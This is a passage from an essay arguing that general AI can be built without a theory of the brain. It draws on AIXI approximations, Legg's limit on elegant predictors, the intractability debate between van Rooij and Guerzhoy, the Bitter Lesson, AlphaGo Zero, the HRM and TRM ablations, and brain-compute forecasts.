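A computer can still approach AIXI's predictions by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how close it has come. A program of 10 bits carries as much weight as 1,024 programs of 20 bits, so one short program that finally produces an output could overturn a prediction based on hundreds of longer ones. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) calls AIXI "only asymptotically computable" and treats it as a standard of optimal behaviour, not as an algorithm. Perfect play in chess is a similar standard, defined by following every line to the end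 of the game, which no computer could do.

Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*. On each turn it runs every program shorter than *l* bits for up to *t* steps, then takes the action with the highest average reward it can prove it will get. This version is computable but far too slow to use. There are 2^100 − 1 programs shorter than 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. To choose one action, a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need some 40,000 years just to run each of these programs for a single step. Each extra bit of length doubles that time.

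Planning takes a lot of computation even when an agent already has a good model of its world. In the version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used, two bits encode the player's action and 24 bits encode the resulting observation and reward. Planning exactly just four moves ahead would mean considering up to 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) possible futures.

### What a small approximation learned

Veness and colleagues replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI with methods that need less computation. Their program samples a limited number of possible futures, from 250 to 25,000 depending on the game, rather than examining them all, and concentrates on the actions that look promising. It predicts each bit of experience using rules that look at no more than the last 32 to 96 bits, rather than using every possible program. It combines the predictions of many such rules and gives simpler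 rules more weight, so it still favours simple explanations, as AIXI does.

The agent was tested on small games without being given the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also give up one point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, it should not open a door, because the average result would be 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If it listens twice and hears the same thing, the chance of being right rises to about 97 per cent and the average result to about +6.7. The agent had to discover from its rewards alone that listening again was worth losing another point.

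| Game | Turns of experience | Futures sampled per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

These are the resources the agent needed to play almost perfectly on an ordinary workstation of the time. The agent matched or beat two other general learning programs on all the games where Veness and colleagues compared them. They also tried it on Pac-Man, hiding the maze's layout and most of the ghosts' movements from it. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is safe.

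Hutter wrote in 2012 that this work had muted the criticism that his approach was only a theory. It showed that a definition without any psychology could lead to a program that learned several unrelated games. But the program needed half a million turns to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. They had made AIXI practical to run by giving up most of its generality, because rules that use only the last 96 bits cannot capture a pattern that depends on earlier bits. A better approximation might give up less, but there is a mathematical limit on how general a simple program can be.

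### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Legg proved this limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), a year before he and Hutter published their measure of universal intelligence. The proof concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

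For any predictor p, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what p predicts:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

If a predictor always guesses 0, every symbol in its opposite sequence is 1. The sequence 111… is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong. A predictor that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last symbol it read would do better on 111…, but it would get every symbol of its own opposite sequence, 1010…, wrong.

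The opposite sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A program can generate it by running p and reversing each answer, and the extra instructions have some fixed length c. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something,

K(opposite sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It cannot learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c > n, or

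K(p) > n − c.

If c is 100 bits, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits. Legg concludes that no computable theory of prediction can be both elegant and highly general. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because an agent that seeks reward has to predict which actions will bring it.

The theorem does not require a complex predictor for every complex sequence, so it does not by itself show that intelligence must be complicated. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random binary digits followed only by 0s. It gets about half of the random digits wrong, then makes no more errors.

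The necessary complexity also has nothing to do with brains. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and whose own complexity is only slightly greater than n. It runs all programs of n bits or fewer side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the symbols so far. To know how long to wait for the programs' output, it must contain the number of these programs that will keep producing symbols forever. That number accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. It is extremely hard to calculate, but it is a fact about programs, so studying people would not reveal it.

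Legg also proved that mathematicians cannot identify very general predictors. In any consistent system of axioms that can express the question, there is a limit on n above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order and print the predictor from the first one that worked. The program would need only some fixed instructions and a few dozen bits to specify n. But it would then be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of axioms. Beyond some point, the search for general learning methods therefore has to become mainly experimental.

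Legg's result limits what anyone can prove about learners, and it applies to both people and machines. The physicist Roger Penrose used a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to argue for a stronger claim, that human minds are not computers of the familiar kind. Hutter answers that Penrose treats minds as infallible deduction machines, which neither people nor intelligent programs have to be.

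#### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem covers all computable sequences, including ones built to defeat a particular predictor. To produce such a sequence in the real world, an adversary would need a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it before every symbol. If the brain is computable, the same construction gives a sequence on which a particular person would always guess wrong, yet people are generally intelligent. A machine's failure on a sequence built to defeat it therefore does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

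Legg gives a more precise reason why the limit may matter little in practice. One simple predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate reasonably fast, meaning that after some point the program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After reading n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches what it has read. Eventually it settles on a program that keeps predicting correctly from then on. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the sequence that always does the opposite of what this predictor predicts takes too long to generate to belong to this class.

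This predictor is short and very general, but it is useless. After 50 symbols it would have to perform up to about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one, and it might make an enormous number of mistakes before it settled. Sequences that need a complex predictor are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute", and there is little reason to think that ordinary experience consists of them. For other sequences, a predictor can in principle be both simple and general, and the difficulty is making it efficient.

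### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every possible way of labelling a set of examples, no learning method beats guessing on examples it has not seen. Suppose there are four pictures, each labelled "yes" or "no", and a learner sees the labels of three. The fourth label could be either. If every labelling is equally likely, the learner has a 50 per cent chance of predicting the fourth label correctly, whatever method it uses.

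*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a similar result about generality. If a system succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts at one task, 80 per cent at another and 10 per cent at a third, its average success rate over any mixture of those tasks is only guaranteed to be at least 10 per cent, because the mixture could consist entirely of the third. Anyone who claims that a system is general therefore has to specify how often each task comes up, or at least rule out some mixtures.

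In practice, the labels of pictures follow regularities. Two photographs of a cat that differ in a few pixels both show a cat, and moving the cat to the left doesn't change the label. A learner that expects such regularities will do badly on most of the mathematically possible labellings but well on the ones it actually meets. Computer scientists call these expectations the learner's inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems do show that every successful learner needs a bias that suits the world it learns about. Copying the brain is one way to get such a bias, since evolution fitted brains to our surroundings. Engineers can also get one from facts about those surroundings, as they did when they made convolutional networks apply the same weights everywhere in an image.

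### The claim that learning from human data is intractable

A short learner might be possible in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for human-like intelligence exists. But they argue that nobody can find it by machine learning in a realistic time.

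They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of all possible behaviours B, some smaller set Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. With some reasonable chance of success, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

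Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time.

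The proof that even this is too hard works by reduction, which means it shows that a fast solution here would also give a fast solution to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in computer science, any method that always solves this problem needs a prohibitive amount of time as the strings grow longer.

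Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance problem could give her method the pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response. They could then test the resulting program on new pairs, and repeat the process several times to guard against bad luck. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, one almost certainly does not. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's theorem rules out, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

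Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems produced in the near future will be mere "decoys". They argue that however much such systems improve, they will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They also argue that dividing the work into separate abilities would not help, because a fast way to combine the pieces would itself be a fast solution to the whole problem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, repeats the conclusion and adds that the sun will die out before anybody creates AGI this way.

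Even if the conclusion were correct, it would not support critics who want brain science to come first. Van Rooij and colleagues apply the result to any method of producing the program, not only machine learning. They also believe that no efficient procedure can generate explanations of the mind, so in their view starting with neuroscience would not work either.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the reduction. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which might follow any pattern a fast program can generate, including ones no person has ever produced. A method that learns very well from human behaviour could fail on those pairs, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem.

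The same reasoning would also rule out tasks that machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" would give an equally good proof that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network learned to do this in 2012. The argument would even prove that machines cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which requires only averaging the pixels.

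Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard puzzles. No known method quickly solves every SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. But if each condition involves only two of the values, a computer can solve the problem quickly. On this reading, van Rooij and colleagues proved that some patterns are unlearnable. Leslie Valiant had already shown something similar in 1984. It is still unknown whether human behaviour is one of those patterns.

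Van Rooij has stressed that the patterns in the proof are not completely arbitrary, since a fast program has to be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak, because it still allows situations to be paired with the output of a cryptographic function, which is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to work out from examples.

A defender could answer that people can do cryptographic calculations too, by hand and given enough time, so human behaviour does include patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy gives several reasons to doubt this reply. People write down intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. The data may also contain the instructions for the calculation. If the person uses a secret key that is not in the data, neither a learner nor another person could predict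 the result, so failing to predict it does not show a lack of intelligence.

Closing the gap would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a proof that this particular pattern is hard to learn. This reverses the usual positions in the dispute, because a sceptic would need a precise model of human behaviour to prove that learning it is impossible, while an engineer can try to build the system without one.

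Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, does not establish that human-like intelligence is learnable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy makes a more positive argument that starts from the fact that the Earth, a physical system, produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. This is the argument from evolution in computer science terms, and the same observation selection effect weakens it. Another difficulty is that intractability describes how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and a single success at one size is very little evidence about that growth.

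A different objection matters more to the separability claim. Dr Ingenia's task counts every behaviour outside the human range as an error, so a machine might be marked down for finding a shorter proof or a better chip design than any person would. Premise 1 requires superior problem-solving, which a system could have while behaving nothing like a person, so even a proof that machines cannot imitate people would not refute premise 4.

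### Short learning algorithms and complex trained models

People who build neural networks write fairly short learning algorithms, even though Legg's theorem might seem to show that engineers must put enormous complexity into an intelligent machine by hand.

Legg's theorem already allows the predictor unlimited data, so it applies to the learning algorithm itself. A learner guaranteed to master every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits would have to be about a billion bits long before it saw any data. The fact that a short algorithm can produce a complex model is therefore not enough to answer Legg. It helps only in combination with the earlier point that the sequences that need a complex learner are practically impossible to compute, which means engineers can give up the guarantee and lose little that matters.

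For data with a more ordinary structure, the complexity can come from outside the learning algorithm. Training is itself a computation, so anyone with the algorithm, the data and the random numbers used along the way could reproduce the finished model exactly. It follows that

K(trained model) ≤ K(learning algorithm) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + c,

where c is again a small constant. Suppose the learning algorithm takes up 100,000 bytes and the finished model has a complexity of a billion bytes. The algorithm can account for at most one ten-thousandth of that complexity, and almost all the rest has to come from the data and the random numbers. The random numbers add length but no knowledge of the world. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or grammar came from its data, unless somebody wrote it into the algorithm.

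Compute is missing from the inequality because running a program for longer does not lengthen its shortest description. But computing can make explicit what a short description only implies. Hutter's example is the rule z → z² + c, where c is a chosen number. Repeating this rule for every point on a plane produces a fractal, a picture with endless detail but tiny Kolmogorov complexity. Similarly, the rules of a board game and an algorithm that learns it by playing against itself may fit on a few pages and still produce, after a great deal of calculation, a strong player with millions of weights. Compute also makes data useful, because finding the regularities in a large body of data requires a search.

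A simple theory can therefore be enough to specify a general problem-solver, and even to write one as a program, but not to make one run in a reasonable time. For that, engineers also need a bias that suits the world, a faster search than trying every program, and plenty of data and compute. Backpropagation, which came from calculus, provides a faster search. Engineers have chosen among possible biases by experiment, much as Legg's result about proofs would suggest. None of this requires a theory of the brain, although one could supply a useful bias sooner.

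The inequality holds whatever the data describe. A model trained on the positions of stars and a model trained on private letters both satisfy it, and their builders may have written the same few pages of code for both. But the letters contain information about how people think, and some of it can end up in the trained model even if nobody intended this.

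## What hardware and algorithm engineering has achieved

Seventy years of AI research offer a practical test of premise 4, the claim that engineers do not need a theory of the brain. If it were false, programs that ignore how people think should have stalled and been overtaken by programs built on an account of human thought. Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, believes the opposite has happened repeatedly.

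### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the cost of computing keeps falling. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. Sutton grants that this always helps at first, but the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge can even hinder progress. A breakthrough eventually comes from researchers who scale up learning or the search through many possibilities.

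Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" warns against building in "how we think we think", such as people's ideas about space or objects, but calls for agents that can make discoveries as people do. Temporal-difference learning grew partly out of animal psychology. A researcher could therefore accept the essay's argument and still study brains in the hope of finding a better learning algorithm.

Sutton's first case is chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching an enormous number of positions. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game complained that people did not play that way. But Deep Blue also contained plenty of human understanding, including openings prepared with help from grandmasters and an evaluation function that recognised about 8,000 patterns. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clearer example of success without human chess knowledge,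 because it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, it won 155 games against the leading program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their handwritten evaluation in 2020 and deleted the handwritten part in 2024.

Sutton simplifies the history of speech recognition. He writes that statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a network of about 15,000 states that its designers had compiled from handwritten rules of grammar and pronunciation. Statistical methods took over the field during the following decades.

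Some modern speech systems still use a small model of human hearing. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned from 680,000 hours of recordings, but its designers first convert each sound to the mel scale, which psychologists derived in the 1930s by asking listeners to judge pitch. A common formula for the scale is m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. The range from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers about 520 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 covers only about 140, so the conversion gives more detail at lower frequencies, where people are better at telling sounds apart. Speech systems can work without this conversion, since Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) learned directly from the sound wave.

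Sutton admits that the vision networks of 2019 still had convolution and certain invariances built in. Rodney Brooks responded within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that people designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People also choose the architecture and label the training images, so in Brooks's view the new methods had only moved the human ingenuity elsewhere.

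Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google soon tested how much convolution mattered. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), they cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer without convolutional layers. When it trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but when it trained first on 300 million images, it matched or beat them. The assumption built into convolution had been making up for a shortage of data, much as Sutton's argument would predict.

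Brooks is right that every successful system, including the transformer, contains human design. This is a good objection to the view that computing power is all that matters, but a much weaker objection to premise 4, because designing a machine is different from modelling a mind.

### AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go provides a more direct test because DeepMind trained versions of the same program with and without human games. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games.

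AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position, the network estimates the probability p that each move is the best one, and the value v of the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N).

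Here Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the network's initial probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the search gradually concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

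The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, and this provides the lesson for the network. If π is the share of simulations in which the search chose each move, and z is +1 or −1 depending on who finally won, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first term improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second makes its suggestions more like the results of the search. A better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

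After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same conditions as that match, and won 100–0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it also had a better network, which explains part of the margin. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on identical data, a newer kind of layer added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win 75 per cent of games.

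For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested how well each network predicted the moves and winners of professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted correctly (per cent) | Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0 | 0.177 |
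| Larger, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3 | 0.180 |

In Go, a better model of how people play did not produce a better player. The network trained on human games was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat the program that used that network within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won, but their figures show the reverse.

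This comparison is between imitation and practice, so it does not show that human games are a bad starting point. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and also used handwritten features. After 40 days and 29 million games of training, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. The handwritten features make it impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to human games, but the match shows that AlphaGo Zero could reach this level without human games.

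AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns. Its play therefore resembled human play because of the game itself, although the program learned in a different order.

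DeepMind did give AlphaGo Zero some knowledge: the rules of Go, a scoring method, a network shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Neuroscience contributed older ideas, such as convolution and a simple response curve for the artificial neurons. Silver and colleagues cite a circuit inspired by the cortex for the response curve. None of this describes how people think about Go. AlphaGo Zero therefore meets even the stronger version of the separability claim, which rules out fitting human data. But it does so only for a game with exact rules, a definite winner and a perfect simulator, and few problems outside games have all three.

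### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more recent comparison began with a design that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented as brain-inspired. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* calls the human brain "a compelling blueprint" for deeper computation. It draws on the observations that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones, that brain rhythms differ in speed, and that feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions.

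The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) accordingly has a fast module L and a slow module H, each with its own internal state:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

The input x is the puzzle, and the model reads its answer from z_H. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another round, up to 16 times. During training, the model receives a correction after each round, a technique called deep supervision. Wang and colleagues note that the two modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms, so HRM uses an idea from neuroscience but does not copy an algorithm from it.

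HRM has only 27 million weights but scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, also describes ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to find out what it contributes.

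Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, untuned for the task, lowered the score by only about five points. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap. The outer loop mattered far more, since going from one round to two added 13 points and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of HRM's performance came from learning the specific puzzles in the evaluation set. When the testers trained it only on the example pairs from those puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31 per cent, against 41 per cent with all of them.

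Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), three brain researchers at MIT, reached a similar conclusion about the hierarchy in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The new model performed about as well as the original, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

#### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, rebuilt HRM without the biological rationale. In the resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the slow state is the current draft of the answer and the fast state is rough working. A single two-layer network updates both.

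| Test | HRM (per cent) | TRM (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Maze-Hard (finding the shortest path) | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 87.4 |

TRM had 7 million weights in the first three tests and 5 million in the Sudoku test, where a version without attention did best. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the TRM paper won first place in the 2025 paper award. However, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, found that both models also store about 449 million weights in a table that identifies individual puzzles, which brings the totals to 476 million for HRM and 456 million for TRM.

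One way in which HRM follows the brain seems to have made it much less accurate. The standard way to train a network with loops is to work backwards through every step, which requires a complete record of what the network did. Wang and colleagues thought brains were unlikely to keep such a record, which also takes a lot of memory, so they worked backwards through only the last step of each module. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with this shortcut, it scored 56.5 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme, hardly better than HRM. Working backwards through a whole cycle of steps raised the score to 87.4 per cent.

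The distinction between fast and slow states has held up better than the original reason for it. TRM scored only 71.9 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme with a single state. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) presented a single-state model that beat TRM by 3.8 points on the same test with equal data, weights and computation. But different parts of that state change at different speeds, and the model reads its answer only from the slower half. They argue that this helps by stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles, which is a statistical explanation.

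Results for language are mixed. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added fast and slow states to a language model with 730 million weights while keeping its size and computation fixed. Scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others, including a fall of 7.2 points on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers had not repeated the runs to measure how much such scores vary by chance. Their model also used one network for both states, whereas HRM's makers use two. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-network language model with a billion weights solved 84.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.1 per cent for an ordinary transformer given the same amount of training computation. On puzzles and similar tasks, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*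 (2026) found neither one network nor two consistently better. The evidence counts against the claim that HRM's hierarchy explained its success on ARC, but does not settle whether a similar hierarchy helps language models.

#### What such comparisons cannot show

Neuroscience may still have contributed to TRM's success, because TRM is a simplified HRM and nobody knows whether anyone would have found the smaller model without the larger one. Benchmark results show that deep supervision accounts for much of HRM's performance, but not where the idea came from. Wang and colleagues say that it, too, came from the brain, where rhythms regulate when learning occurs. But they also cite earlier work on neural networks that used a similar technique, and ARC Prize compares the outer loop to that of the Universal Transformer, an existing design.

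The failure of one loose analogy also does not show what a faithful copy of a brain algorithm would achieve. HRM's developers applied a general observation about speeds in the cortex to transformer layers, which do not resemble cortical circuits. A neuroscientist could reasonably say that the experiment tested very little neuroscience. The success of the method without a theory of the brain is enough for premise 4, although one comparison cannot settle which route is quicker.

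### The brain as a yardstick for hardware

Forecasters who do not expect engineers to copy the brain have still used it to estimate how much computing power a general intelligence might need. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count the signals that synapses receive. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

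Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that matching it is unlikely to require more than 10^21.

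Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one such chip has the raw computing power of a human brain. The estimate assumes the right software, and the critics say that developing it requires a theory of the brain.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to find that software by training. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI with several biological quantities. The lowest is the computation one brain performs from birth to the age of about 32, which is 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds). The highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations.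 Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data the networks of 2020 would need if they were about as large as a brain. Combined with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms, the estimates gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the approach on the grounds that brains and computers use energy and calculation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Hans Moravec had tried something similar in 1988, when he estimated the brain at 10^13 operations a second and expected a supercomputer with human abilities by about 2010. Supercomputers passed 10^13 in 2002 but were nowhere near human abilities in 2010. Cotra's defenders can answer that her report does not assume a machine will need what a brain needs. It spreads its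 probability over 17 orders of magnitude, which honestly reflects how little is known. But with a range that wide, the forecast date depends mostly on the other assumptions.

One of those assumptions, which had nothing to do with biology, turned out to be badly wrong. Cotra supposed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the halving time for language models was about eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180.

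In 2022 Cotra moved her even-chance date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and progress since then suggests that even this may be too late. The lowest anchor, the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, gave a date that was too early. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some twenty times the figure for a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world in the sense Cotra meant. Comparisons with the brain have therefore been a poor guide to timing. They have also been used only for forecasting, so a mistake in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation would change a forecast but not the design of any machine.

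### Results from late 2026

The most general systems of 2026 are language models that companies train further by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. The companies do not publish full designs, but the known ingredients are those of earlier systems: weighted connections, backpropagation, attention and reward. Neuroscience and psychology contributed to some of these decades ago.

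METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon, mainly on software tasks, was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The measure depends on how long skilled people take, but not on how their brains do the work. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace an employee for 27 hours.

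A result in mathematics can be tested by proof, without even a comparison to human performance, and one recent example comes from a problem that does not involve brains. Linear programming means finding the best result within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and material it has. Mathematicians had known efficient methods since 1979, but the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, which avoids this, in a list of problems for the next century. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released one that its AI had found. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) describes the problem as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI's AI also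 solved the other.

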